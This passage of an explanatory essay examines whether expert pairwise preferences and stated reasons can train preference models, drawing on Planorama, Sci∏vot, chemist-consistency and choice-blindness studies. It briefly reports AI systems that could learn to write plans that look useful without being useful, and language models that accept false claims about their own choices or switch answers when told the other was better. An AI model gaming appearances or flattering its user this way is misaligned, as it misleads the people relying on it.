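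Testing the first premise requires measuring how well the options work. StudentBench measured students' learning gains, but the tutors' results were too close to show whether the reviewers had picked the better tutors.

### Planorama

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, built a website called Planorama, where 126 people answered 300 questions with the help of written plans. Half the questions were math problems and half were trivia questions, such as where the first tsar was born, that required several facts. Language models wrote two plans for each question without giving away the answer.

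Most participants first saw both plans in random order and picked the one they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or called a tie. The site then gave them one of the two plans at random, so some people carried out plans they had rejected and the researchers could see how those plans performed. The site showed the plan one step at a time, and participants had a calculator or a search tool and three minutes per question. They made 5,584 comparisons and carried out plans 4,388 times, or about seven times per plan.

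Balepur and colleagues counted a plan as helpful if people who used it got the answer right on their first try and got there quickly. Simple averages could mislead, because a poor plan might happen to go to good problem-solvers. So the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of the questions together. For accuracy, the model is

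$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

Here θ is the skill of person *j*, β is the difficulty of question-and-plan combination *i*, and γ is how sharply success depends on skill. When γ is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with a person and a question in place of two competitors. A second equation uses the same skill and difficulty to predict how long correct answers take. Both plans in a pair are for the same question, so the plan with the lower difficulty is the more helpful one.

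The plan that most users preferred was the more helpful one for 52.0% of the mathematics questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. Each figure is based on 150 questions, so neither is clearly different from guessing. The combined figure is 53.8%, with an error range of about 48% to nearly 60%. The result was similar when the researchers defined helpfulness by accuracy alone, by time alone or by simple averages.

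These figures may understate people's judgement. It takes about 290 attempts at each plan to tell one that works 80% of the time from one that works 70% of the time, and Planorama had about seven. Some of the plans labelled more helpful were therefore probably not, and wrong labels pull any predictor's measured accuracy towards 50%. If people recognised the better plan 70% of the time and the labels were also right 70% of the time, people's choices would match the labels in only 58% of pairs.

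Balepur and colleagues also made a comparison that avoids this problem because it doesn't need the labels. They compared people who happened to receive the plan they had picked with people who received the one they had rejected, and the two groups rarely differed in accuracy or speed. This also counts against the idea that each person knows which plan suits them but a majority vote hides these individual differences.

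### Why weaker plans looked better

Balepur and colleagues checked whether five simple features of the plans predicted preference or helpfulness. Users preferred plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step. In trivia they also preferred plans that repeated more of the question's wording. None of the features predicted which mathematics plans helped, but shorter plans did help in trivia, so preferring them wasn't always a mistake. The features explained only 12 to 14% of the variation in users' preferences.

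The same features explained much more of the preferences of AI judges (GPT-4o and six reward models), 37% in mathematics and 58% in trivia. The reward models picked the more helpful plan in 51 to 60% of pairs, so an AI system trained on their scores could learn to write plans that look useful without being useful.

Judging by the percentages, most users preferred the more helpful plan for 152 questions and the less helpful one for 129, and users split evenly on the other 19. The researchers read all 129 pairs in which the less helpful plan won. Some flaws showed up only when somebody used the plan. One question was which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces. Users preferred a plan that looked this up in a single search, but when somebody tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The rejected plan used two smaller searches, and everyone who followed it got the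 right answer.

Attractive wording may also have misled people. Two plans for a question about the director Andrew Stanton were nearly the same, except that one told users to find his "major films" and the other his "biggest box office hit". Users preferred the second, but five of them typed that phrase into the search tool and landed on the wrong page. In a basketball problem, most users picked a plan that used the familiar method of adding up points over the whole season, but only 30% of those who used it answered correctly. Everyone who used the other plan, which worked game by game, answered correctly. The researchers inferred these explanations from the plans, and each accuracy figure comes from only a few people.

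The researchers also examined 100 failed attempts to follow the least helpful plans, some by people and some by a GPT-4o agent. For both, most failures came from carrying out a correct step badly, so a careful check of the plans for errors wouldn't have caught them. One person, for example, had to multiply by the number of letters in "Jessica" and used six instead of seven.

Planorama's participants came from university courses and online forums, and most had no special expertise in choosing plans. A mission planner has seen how hundreds of earlier plans turned out and may have learned from them to spot plans that will fail, but the study's results can't show whether this happens.

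### Experts who predicted results

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 AI researchers to predict which of two ideas from published papers had done better on a set of benchmarks. A pair might be two methods for improving a language model's reasoning. Five researchers with relevant backgrounds judged each of the 45 pairs, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), which gives no sign that they could pick the better idea, though with so few pairs their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 64%.

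Individuals agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time. This is weaker evidence of shared knowledge than it seems, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people tossing coins would agree with their majority about 69% of the time.

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compares expert reviewers' scores for research ideas before and after the ideas were carried out. Reviewers who read the proposals gave ideas from an AI system an average of 6.0 out of ten for expected effectiveness and ideas from human researchers 4.8. Then 43 researchers each carried out one idea, chosen at random within their preferred topics, and new reviewers scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from. The average for the AI ideas fell to 4.1, while the average for the human ideas stayed at 4.8. The final gap could be due to chance, but it is unlikely that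 chance explains why the AI ideas' scores fell so much more.

Reviewers' scores before and after they had experimental results were only weakly correlated in most cases. A preference model fitted to the first set of reviews would have learned to favour the AI ideas, and the results did not support that preference. These were scores rather than pairwise choices, and the second set were still human judgements, though informed by the experimental results.

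Research ideas are especially hard to judge because nobody knows whether they will work, which is why researchers try them. Experts may do much better at choosing between plans of a familiar kind, but this needs testing in each field.

### What Sci∏vot's 73.4% measures

People did better in a recent study of decisions made midway through research projects. *Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) draws on six months in which senior researchers supervised AI agents running 26 scientific projects and repeatedly corrected the agents. Each of the 248 cases pairs the agent's original plan with a plan based on the correction. A judge sees both plans and the project's records from before the correction, then picks the plan to pursue.

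In one case, an agent found that a small language model scored zero on three groups of programming tasks, and proposed testing a larger model. The senior researcher kept the small one. A later audit showed that the scoring program had failed to extract the answers from the model's text, and after regrading, 70 of the 480 answers were marked correct. The agent would have tested the larger model with the same faulty scorer.

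Thirteen PhD students and postdocs who had not worked on the projects provided the human baseline. They could ask an AI assistant to explain the records, but made the final choice themselves. They picked the corrected plan in 182 of the 248 cases, or 73.4%.

Newcomers to a project, with an AI assistant's help, picked the plan based on the senior researcher's correction 73.4% of the time. The study doesn't measure how often they picked the plan that led to better science, because it has no trial in which both plans started from the same point. Later events support some of the corrections, as in the scoring case, but a language model wrote the corrected plan with hindsight, since it could read the project's full history.

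The best AI model, GPT-6 Astra, picked the corrected plan 59.5% of the time at a medium reasoning setting and 63.5% at its best. The other four models scored between 29% and 39% at the medium setting. Sun and colleagues kept almost only cases on which the models' answers varied, so these scores don't describe research decisions in general. Because they didn't also select cases by people's answers, the gap between people and models might differ on a random sample of decisions.

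All five models did better without the project records, averaging 55.8% against 39.2% with them. The records included the agents' own mistaken explanations. In the scoring case, Claude Opus 5 accepted the claim in one note that earlier checks had ruled out a scoring fault. In a preference experiment, showing the scheduler's justification beside a plan could mislead the experts in the same way. Sun and colleagues didn't test people without the records, so we don't know whether the notes also misled people.

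### How consistent experts are

The second premise, that choices reflect what the expert recognises, would be doubtful if experts gave different answers to the same question. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) measured this among chemists at the drug company Novartis. The chemists saw two molecules and said which they would follow up in the early search for a drug. The researchers kept the question vague so that they would answer quickly and intuitively.

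In two trial rounds, with nine and then 14 chemists, everyone in a round judged the same 200 pairs. They also judged 20 pairs a second time, in a different order and with the sides shuffled. The researchers reported agreement as kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.40 between chemists in the first round and 0.32 in the second. It averaged 0.60 and 0.59 between a chemist's first and second answers to the same pair. If chance agreement is 50%, two chemists agreed on about 66 to 70% of pairs, and a chemist repeated their choice about 80% of the time.

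Two chemists disagreed with each other 30 to 34% of the time, and a single chemist disagreed with themselves 20% of the time. If all the chemists had the same preferences and differed only through slips, these rates would be equal, so slips explain only part of the disagreement between chemists. If slips are equally common on every pair, two chemists' settled preferences must differ on roughly a fifth of pairs.

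The true rate of slips may be higher, because the chemists judged the repeated pairs within the same round and may have remembered some of their answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between the same AI-written answers again three days later. Choices they had originally marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on those marked "much better".

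An earlier study of chemists found even less agreement. Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012), in *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, asked 19 chemists to select the ones worth developing from about 4,000 small molecules. At least three quarters of the chemists agreed on only 8% of the molecules, and they rejected most of those. But the chemists judged molecules one at a time, and some accepted 7% of them while others accepted 97%. Two chemists who ranked the molecules identically would still disagree often if one was much stricter. Pairwise choices avoid the effect of differences in strictness. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judging paintings also agreed more when they compared pairs than when they gave scores.

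Experts in other fields also often disagree. In *GDPval* (2025), experts compared pieces of work from their own occupations without knowing who or what had produced them. They agreed 71% of the time, although each comparison took over an hour. Experts comparing AI-generated research ideas in *Ideation Arena* (2026) agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time, with ties counted as half.

### What averaging does to disagreement

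Two planners may choose differently for several reasons. One may have made an error, such as misreading a delivery time, and would change the choice if somebody pointed it out. They may know different things or face different circumstances, so that each choice is right for the person who made it. Or they may agree on all the facts but care about different things.

Averaging experts' choices reduces random errors but makes shared errors worse. If five planners share a preference and each errs independently on 11% of pairs, roughly the rate implied by the chemists' repeated choices, the majority will be wrong on only about 1%. But if experts tend to favor complicated plans that don't work, so that each picks the better plan only 40% of the time, a majority of five will pick it just 32% of the time. Wen and colleagues found signs of this tendency in their experts, who were often misled on pairs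 where the more mathematically complex idea had done worse.

A stable ranking is weak evidence of a correct one. *Ideation Arena* repeatedly recalculated its ranking of AI systems using only half the experts. The new rankings had an average correlation of 0.98 with the original, even though individual experts often disagreed. Averaging had removed the noise, but any bias the experts shared would remain in every ranking.

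When experts disagree because their circumstances differ, averaging their choices discards useful information. Kutchukian and colleagues point out that several different drugs can work against the same target, so two chemists may both be right to choose different molecules if each choice suits the chemist's own skills. An average would recommend the more popular molecule to both. It would be better to record the circumstances as features, so that the model can learn when each choice is right.

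When experts differ in taste, like the panel split between punctuality and cost, following the majority means deciding whose taste should count. A model fitted to pooled choices can't distinguish a group in which 60% of members always pick the first option from one in which every member picks it 60% of the time. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter needs to record who made each choice and have several people judge the same pairs, with each person judging some pairs twice.

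In their main round, Choung and colleagues collected more than 5,000 choices from 35 chemists and treated the chemists as "a single labelling oracle". They showed each pair of molecules to only one chemist, which let them cover many more molecules. Their model predicted unseen choices with a score of about 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But because no two chemists judged the same pair, nobody can tell which of the model's errors came from slips and which from chemists who wanted different things.

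The same study shows how the argument's conclusion can be wrong even when a model predicts choices fairly well. The researchers used the model's scores to steer a program that designs molecules. They found it useful to stop the program once the scores neared the most extreme values in their data, because it otherwise went on to produce odd and sometimes chemically invalid molecules that the model scored highly. The chemists had never judged anything like these molecules, so nothing in their choices trained the model to give them low scores.

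### When there is no outcome to check

A defender of preference learning can reply that many choices have no outcome to check them against. If a collector prefers one painting to another, no later measurement will show that they were wrong. In matters of taste, the better option for a person is the one they prefer, at least once they have looked properly at both. The first premise is then nearly true by definition, and the experimenter only has to worry about slips and changes of mind.

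The reply is right about paintings, but it covers only part of most expert decisions. A transport plan has measurable results, such as when the cargo arrived and how much fuel the aircraft burned. Records of past flights can't settle how much extra fuel is worth burning to avoid an hour's delay, because that is a value judgement. An experimenter can use those records to predict lateness and fuel use, and use the planner's choices to learn how to trade one against the other. If the experimenter tries to learn both from the choices, a planner's mistaken belief about which plan will be late will look like a preference.

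Even an outcome measure contains value judgements. Planorama rewarded speed as well as accuracy, but someone might reasonably prefer a slower plan that taught them more. Balepur and colleagues accept that preferences still matter, and warn that AI systems trained only on what helps people could become paternalistic.

### Using outcomes, trials and predictions

The most direct remedy is to see how the options turn out, and the main obstacle is cost. The researchers who carried out ideas for Si and colleagues spent an average of 103 hours each. At $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, that comes to about $2,660 per idea, not counting computing and reviews. Planorama's whole user study cost $4,000, but its tasks took at most three minutes.

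Outcomes are also usually observed for only one of the two options. If planners always fly the plan they prefer, nobody finds out how the rejected one would have done. Planorama solved this by assigning plans at random. A real operation could choose at random when the planner has little preference between two acceptable plans, which would sacrifice little and gradually build up a fair comparison.

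A model can then learn from many outcomes together. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of research ideas with known results and let it search earlier papers. It picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 new pairs, up from about 52% before training. On the 45 pairs that experts also judged, it got 29 right (64.4%), only seven more than the experts did, which could be luck. The result on the full set is much stronger evidence that a model can learn something useful from past outcomes.

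Another remedy is to let experts try the options before choosing. A trial would have exposed the failed search in the Auckland Aces plan. But people who have tried both options may still prefer the one that works less well. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024), people annotated videos with and without an AI assistant. They performed better with it, but afterwards they preferred working without it in several respects. The researchers suggest that the assistant made some low performers work to a higher standard than they would have chosen.

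The experimenter can ask for a prediction as well as a preference. A planner could say which plan they prefer and, separately, which is more likely to arrive on time. The experimenter can check the prediction later and, after a few dozen flights, would know whether the planner can foresee delays, and whether the model should rely on the planner or on the flight records to estimate them. Asking for predictions doesn't make people better judges. Planorama's users were already predicting which plan would help them, and Wen and colleagues' experts were predicting benchmark results.

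## Experts' reasons: how they are recorded and how far they are true

A rationale is the reason a person records for a choice. If a planner picks a plan that is both earlier and cheaper, the choice doesn't show which advantage mattered. Asking the planner is an easy way to find out, but people often give reasons that aren't true.

Whether a reason is true depends on what kind of claim it is. "On-time delivery comes first" can be a report of what caused a choice, a justification for other people, or a general rule. Suppose a planner picks the punctual plan for the Djibouti mission and writes that sentence, but picked the plan because it was at the top of the screen, and would have picked the cheap plan if that had been at the top. The sentence is then false as a report of the cause. It may still be a good justification, because the plan does arrive on time, and a commander would accept that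 as grounds for flying it. Whether it is true as a general rule depends on the planner's other choices. It is false if the planner accepts a six-hour delay next week to save four hours in the air.

A preference model needs the cause or the rule to predict a planner's choices. The justification matters more to people who must approve the plan or who are arguing about how planners ought to choose. A planner who is asked "Why did you choose this plan?" will probably write a justification if they expect a superior to read the answer, even though the question sounds like it is about the cause.

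### Ways of recording a reason

| Method | When the expert does it | Cost | What a learner can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | usually just after the choice | a sentence or two of writing | any consideration, but somebody must translate the words into features |
| Ticking features | just after the choice | a few seconds | a named feature that fits straight into the model |
| Rating each criterion | before or after the overall choice | one more question per criterion | a separate preference on each criterion |
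| Highlighting passages | while reading, or just after the choice | a few seconds per passage | the part of the text that mattered |
| Thinking aloud | during the choice | slower choices, then hours of transcribing and coding | the features the expert considered, and in what order |
| Interview afterwards | after a session | up to an hour for the expert and an interviewer | rules, exceptions and thresholds |

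Free text can reveal features that nobody thought to record. For example, a planner can write that crews have had trouble at one of the airfields. Tick boxes are much quicker to fill in and the answers need no translation, but experts can choose only from the reasons the experimenter listed.

StudentBench, for example, collects ratings on each criterion through eight questions about each pair of lesson plans. A learner can fit a separate model to each criterion, then estimate how the criteria combine into the overall choice. Highlighting works only for written options, and it shows where the reviewer noticed something but not what they noticed. Reviewers need at least two colours, because they may mark a paragraph of a lesson plan either because they admired it or because they found a mistake in it.

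Thinking aloud and interviews are too slow for thousands of choices, but before an experiment they help researchers find out which features to record. If several planners read out the delivery times of both plans and then choose without looking further, lateness should be one of those features.

A model that learns from ticked features also needs a definition of what a tick means. *Explaining Qualitative Preference Models*, by Visser, Hindriks and Jonker, defines the reason for a preference as the criterion that decided it. For a planner who ranks features strictly, this is the most important feature on which the two plans differ.

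With this definition, a tick can be much more informative than the choice. Plans 3 and 4 for the Djibouti mission differ on all four features. If a basic crew is better, plan 3 wins on everything except crew type. Choosing plan 3 therefore rules out only the six orders of importance that put crew type first, leaving 18 of the 24. If the planner also ticks lateness as the deciding feature, lateness must come first, and only six orders remain. If the tick is wrong, however, the planner's true order is not among those six.

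The definition works less well for a planner who weighs features against each other. Visser and colleagues point out that in such models high scores on some criteria can make up for a low score on another, so no single criterion need be decisive. With the invented weights used earlier, a planner who says "because it was on time" identifies the feature that contributed more, but doesn't say how much the extra flying counted against the punctual plan.

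### Stockings and job applicants

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) provides the best-known evidence against taking stated reasons at face value. In one experiment, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

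This is a hard test, because nothing about the stockings could have been a true reason for preferring one pair. Two transport plans do differ in lateness and cost, so a planner who names one of those differences has a fair chance of being right. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations where people would be wrong about themselves, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

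People also claim influences that didn't exist. In another experiment, some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but when the experimenter asked about it, 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating. A list of tick boxes could lead experts to make the same mistake, because it suggests causes they might not otherwise have thought of.

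Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran an experiment that helps show when reasons are accurate. Women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts: whether the applicant was described as attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee at her interview, and had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader made four judgements about the applicant, then said how much each fact had affected each judgement. Because different readers saw different facts, the researchers could work out the true effects. They also asked outsiders, who hadn't seen any file, to guess how such facts would affect their own judgements.

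| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with the true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much the reader liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers knew what had affected their judgement of intelligence but were wrong about what had affected their other judgements. In every case, their reports closely resembled the outsiders' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause it, as an outsider would, rather than by looking up its cause in memory. Both groups were right about intelligence because everyone knows that a good academic record ought to count towards it.

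The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each is calculated from only five facts. The researchers also averaged the reports over all the readers, which would hide any reader who described her own reasons more accurately than the rest. Critics later objected to the statistical tests, reanalysed the data, and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasons.

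A true reason is equally useful for a preference model whether the planner arrives at it by introspection or by knowing what planners usually care about. But collecting the reason from the expert adds little if another planner, told only which plan was chosen, could have guessed it equally well, so the most valuable reasons are the true ones that a colleague wouldn't have guessed.

### Defending a choice one did not make

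The stockings experiment shows that the shoppers' reasons, as a group, left out something that had affected their choices. It can't show which shoppers were wrong, because some would have picked the rightmost pair anyway. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to identify individuals whose reasons were wrong. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

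People noticed the swap at once in only 13% of the 354 swapped trials, and in at most 26% if we include trials where they later said they had suspected something. They were about as likely to miss the swap when the two faces looked very different as when they looked similar. Johansson and colleagues called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

When people explained why they had chosen a face they had actually rejected, their reasons were very similar to those they gave for faces they had chosen. Raters who didn't know which reasons were for which faces found the same confidence, detail and emotion in both sets. Some reasons could only have been about the rejected face, as when someone who had picked a blonde said she liked the dark hair. Others fitted the face originally chosen, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said she had chosen the woman for her smile.

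The effect also occurs with things other than faces. Hall (2010) reports an experiment in which people chose between two tastes or two smells, and then unknowingly sampled the one they had rejected. They noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran the test on 50 people recruited online. Each compared 20 pairs of AI answers, the kind of work that reward models depend on. For four of the pairs, the page where they gave their reason showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected. They objected in 18 of the 200 cases.

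One participant had chosen an answer that explained that Lucifer's name, the "morning star", refers to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised that answer for its specific and accurate information.

Wu used language models to sort the reasons by the answer they described, and then checked the results by hand.

| What the person wrote | Cases | Share |
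|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not their choice | 18 | 9.0% |
| A reason that fitted the answer they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| A reason that fitted the answer they had rejected | 42 | 21.0% |
| A reason too vague to fit either answer in particular | 71 | 35.5% |

Of the 111 reasons that fitted one answer in particular, 62% fitted the answer the person had really chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. So recorded reasons carry some information about the original choice. But in the other 42 cases, people specifically praised an answer they had just turned down, so the detail and confidence of a reason are weak evidence that it is true.

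Several features of the experiment made the swaps easy to miss. The page showed only one answer, without its label, whereas many professional labelling systems keep both answers visible. The participants' choices agreed with the existing labels for those pairs only 56.1% of the time, barely more than guessing, so many of them may not have cared much which answer they chose. The 9% figure also excludes people who must have noticed a swap but didn't object, since nine people who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

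Wu's claim that choice blindness corrupts the choices used to train reward models goes further than the evidence. Participants had already made their choices when the chosen answer was swapped for the rejected one, and no such swap happens in ordinary labelling. The experiment is better evidence about the reasons recorded with the choices, since many people could evidently have written an equally good reason for the opposite choice.

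A mistaken reason can also affect later choices. In an experiment Wu cites, people who had received the wrong face went on to choose in line with the false preference. So if a software fault makes a labelling system show the wrong answer, the system could change the expert's later choices as well as record a wrong reason.

Replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. Wu had 15 language models choose between answers, then calmly told each model that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. The models could see their earlier reply, so the test partly measured whether they reread it. When that reply gave a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. In a separate test, the experimenter correctly stated the model's choice but said the other answer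 was much better. Of the 13 models that took this test in its proper form, the median switched 91.4% of the time. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### When giving a reason changes the choice

So far the reason came after the choice, but asking for the reason first can change the choice. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' opinions of strawberry jams with experts' ratings. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the students tasted five jams and rated how much they liked each one, and half of them wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking the jams before rating them. The ratings of those who wrote reasons agreed less with the experts' ratings.

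Wilson and Schooler then studied a choice more important to students, that of college courses. Of 243 students, some analysed their reasons, some rated every course on every attribute, and the rest, the control group, did neither. The first two groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the control group's did. *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions*, a 2009 paper that summarises the experiment, adds that students in the control group were more likely to register in advance for highly rated courses.

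Wilson and Schooler think the two tasks did harm in different ways. Looking for reasons draws attention to whatever is easy to put into words, which may not be what makes a jam good. Rating every attribute makes the options look more alike, since nearly every course has some good feature. Asking for ratings on eight criteria before the overall choice may therefore make that choice discriminate less between the options.

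Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of a good choice, particularly for jam, because people's tastes can reasonably differ. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that opinions formed after thinking about reasons might be better informed and less impulsive. They still expect thinking about reasons to do harm, because people often form satisfactory preferences without it. The students were also novices. A planner who has explained hundreds of plans to colleagues can probably already say what matters in a plan, and may be less easily misled by trying to put it into words.

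Asking for the choice before the reason is easy, but it protects only the first choice. By the second pair, the expert expects to be asked for a reason and may prefer the plan that is easier to defend. To test for this, the experimenter can ask for reasons in a randomly assigned half of the sessions and compare the choices with those in the other half. If experts who give reasons put noticeably more weight on flying hours, which are easy to cite, then asking for reasons has changed their preferences.

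### What experts know about their own weights

Experts might know themselves better than shoppers and students do. Judgment analysis, also called policy capturing, tests this by comparing the weights experts say they use with the weights their decisions imply. An expert judges many cases described by the same few cues, or features. The researcher finds the weighted sum of the cues that best reproduces the judgments. The expert also states how much they relied on each cue, for instance by dividing 100 points among the cues. For pairwise choices, the stated weights can be compared with those of a fitted preference model.

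Nisbett and Wilson discuss a 1971 review of such studies by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein. In most of the studies, stockbrokers judged shares from figures such as growth potential and earnings ratio, or clinical psychologists diagnosed patients from their scores on a personality questionnaire. Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that experts had poor insight into their own judgement. Every study that allowed a comparison of the stated and fitted weights found serious discrepancies between them.

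Nisbett and Wilson were more struck by how much the experts got right. Nearly all the studies found some correspondence between the two sets of weights, and Nisbett and Wilson could find almost no other evidence of accurate self-report anywhere. They attributed the correspondence to training. Clinical psychologists learn in class that a high score on the schizophrenia scale indicates severe illness, so they can state that rule whether or not they can observe themselves following it.

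They proposed a control that tests this explanation. The researcher asks each stockbroker what weights a typical colleague uses, then checks whether those weights predict the stockbroker's own decisions as well as the weights the stockbroker claims to use. If they do, the stockbroker has reported only what the profession believes.

More recently, Kutchukian and colleagues studied chemists selecting molecules, fitted a model to each chemist's selections, and found that one or two properties usually accounted for them. The chemists thought they had used more properties, and they were often unaware that a particular property, such as the molecule's size, had made a difference. A preference model that included every property the chemists named would have had many features that hardly affected their choices.

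Stated and measured importance can differ even when experts know their own preferences, because "importance" has more than one meaning. Suppose a planner's utility falls by 2 for each hour of lateness and by 0.5 for each flying hour. The planner gives lateness 80 points and flying hours 20, which is the correct ratio per hour. But if the plans in the experiment typically differ by one hour in lateness and four hours in the air, each feature typically changes the utility by 2, and a researcher who measures influence in that way will find that they matter equally. The planner would seem to lack self-insight, although the planner rated the effect of one hour and the researcher measured the effect of a typical difference between plans. It helps to ask about a definite exchange, such as how many flying hours are worth an hour's delay.

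The fitted weights can also be wrong, for instance if late plans in the data nearly always have poor rest stops too. The expert's statement may well be more accurate then.

Another problem is that people rarely have to divide 100 points among cues. Reilly and Doherty gave their subjects the easier task of picking out their own fitted weights from a collection that also contained other people's, and many could do it. So people may recognise a description of how they choose even when they can't produce one. This supports showing experts what a model has inferred about them, as well as asking them for reasons.

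### What people can report

Several critics accept the experiments but reject the conclusion that people don't know their own minds. *Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 paper on the stockings experiment, argues that Nisbett and Wilson's followers have confused a decision process with its causes. On this view, introspection is supposed to reveal what happened in the decision, but need not also reveal what caused it to happen. For example, a shopper may truthfully report that she compared the fabrics and thought the last pair felt finest, and be wrong only about why it felt finest.

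This is a good defence of the shopper's honesty, but it is less useful for fitting a preference model. If the model gives weight to the feel of the fabric because she gave that as her reason, it will make bad predictions about the next four pairs, because their position led her to choose as she did.

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports by distinguishing between ways of asking for them. People can report what is passing through their attention while they work, and saying it aloud may slow them down but needn't change what they do. But asking them to explain themselves makes them think about something they would otherwise have ignored. Asking later relies on memory, and people fill the gaps with guesses.

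The two sides disagree less than it might seem. Nisbett and Wilson also believe that people know what they are attending to at a given moment, and they acknowledge that their experiments don't rule out accurate reports from people who are interrupted in the middle of a decision. But they deny that people can observe the effect of what they attended to. Both sides would therefore accept a planner's report of having looked at the delivery times first, but only a further test would show that the delivery times decided the choice.

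A skilled interviewer may help people say more about a choice afterwards. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with swapped faces, but for some choices an interviewer helped participants describe in detail how they had chosen. With that help, they noticed about four swaps in five. This suggests that much choice blindness comes from paying little attention to one's own choice. But noticing a swap shows only that people remember what they chose, and they could still be wrong about why they chose it. Interviewing an expert about every choice would also take far too long in a session of 100 pairs.

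Researchers also disagree more generally about how often people are unaware of what influences them. In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) criticised how researchers had measured awareness. Sher and Winkielman (2014) replied that the criticism was convincing but that Newell and Shanks had understated the evidence for unconscious influences. Dewey reports in *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious* that Newell and Shanks argue in a later book that much of this evidence fails to replicate. Choice blindness experiments in several settings have found low detection rates, but whether people notice a swap doesn't show how often their ordinary reasons are false.

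### Which reasons to trust

Nisbett and Wilson expect reasons to be accurate when the real cause was noticeable and plausible, and there were few other plausible causes to confuse it with. A planner who rejects a plan because it arrives three days late meets these conditions. An expert applying a rule they learned in training does too, especially if somebody regularly checks that they follow it.

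Experts deserve much less trust when they deny that position, order or the other options on the screen affected their choice. These influences seem too silly to be reasons, so people don't report them. The experimenter should randomise the display, which deals with these influences whether or not the expert is aware of them. Readers should also be cautious about the precise weights experts say they gave to different considerations, and about reasons given long after the choice. Nisbett and Wilson expect such reasons to become more stereotyped as memory fades.

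Some reasons are too vague to teach a model anything, even if they are true. An experimenter can find these by showing a colleague both options and the recorded reason, and checking whether the colleague can tell which option the expert chose. More than a third of the reasons in Wu's experiment would probably have failed this check.

### Changing only the named feature

The best test of a causal reason is to change only the feature it names and ask the expert to choose again. Suppose a planner picks a plan that arrives on time over a late one that uses two fewer flying hours, "because it was on time". The experimenter edits the late plan so that it also arrives on time. If lateness was the reason, the planner should now switch to the edited plan. If the planner prefers the airfields on the first plan's route, they will probably stay with it.

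People sometimes make mistakes, so the experimenter should repeat the test on a similar pair. Planners who weigh features against each other will switch less reliably. With the invented weights used earlier, the edit lowers their chance of picking the punctual plan from 73% to 27%, so testing them takes more pairs.

The test works only if the other features favour the rejected plan. If the chosen plan was both earlier and cheaper, a planner who cared about lateness may still choose it after the edit because it is still cheaper. The planner may also remember the reason they gave and switch to look consistent. To guard against this, the experimenter can mix the edited pairs with others later in the session, and include some in which a feature the planner didn't name has changed. A planner who also switches after those edits was influenced by more than the named feature.

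An experimenter can easily change one number in a table of plans, but changing only one property of a written answer is much harder. For example, removing a factual error may also shorten the answer, and then the experimenter won't know which change mattered to the expert.

The expert can also make the edit. In *Inverse Counterfactual for AI-Assisted Decision Support*, Ramon Alaman, Lafond and colleagues (2025) had 44 university students and employees choose how an aircraft should avoid a storm. In 20 cases, after picking the best and second-best options, the participants changed one feature to make the second-best option preferable. The edit shows which feature the person thinks was decisive and how far it would have to change.

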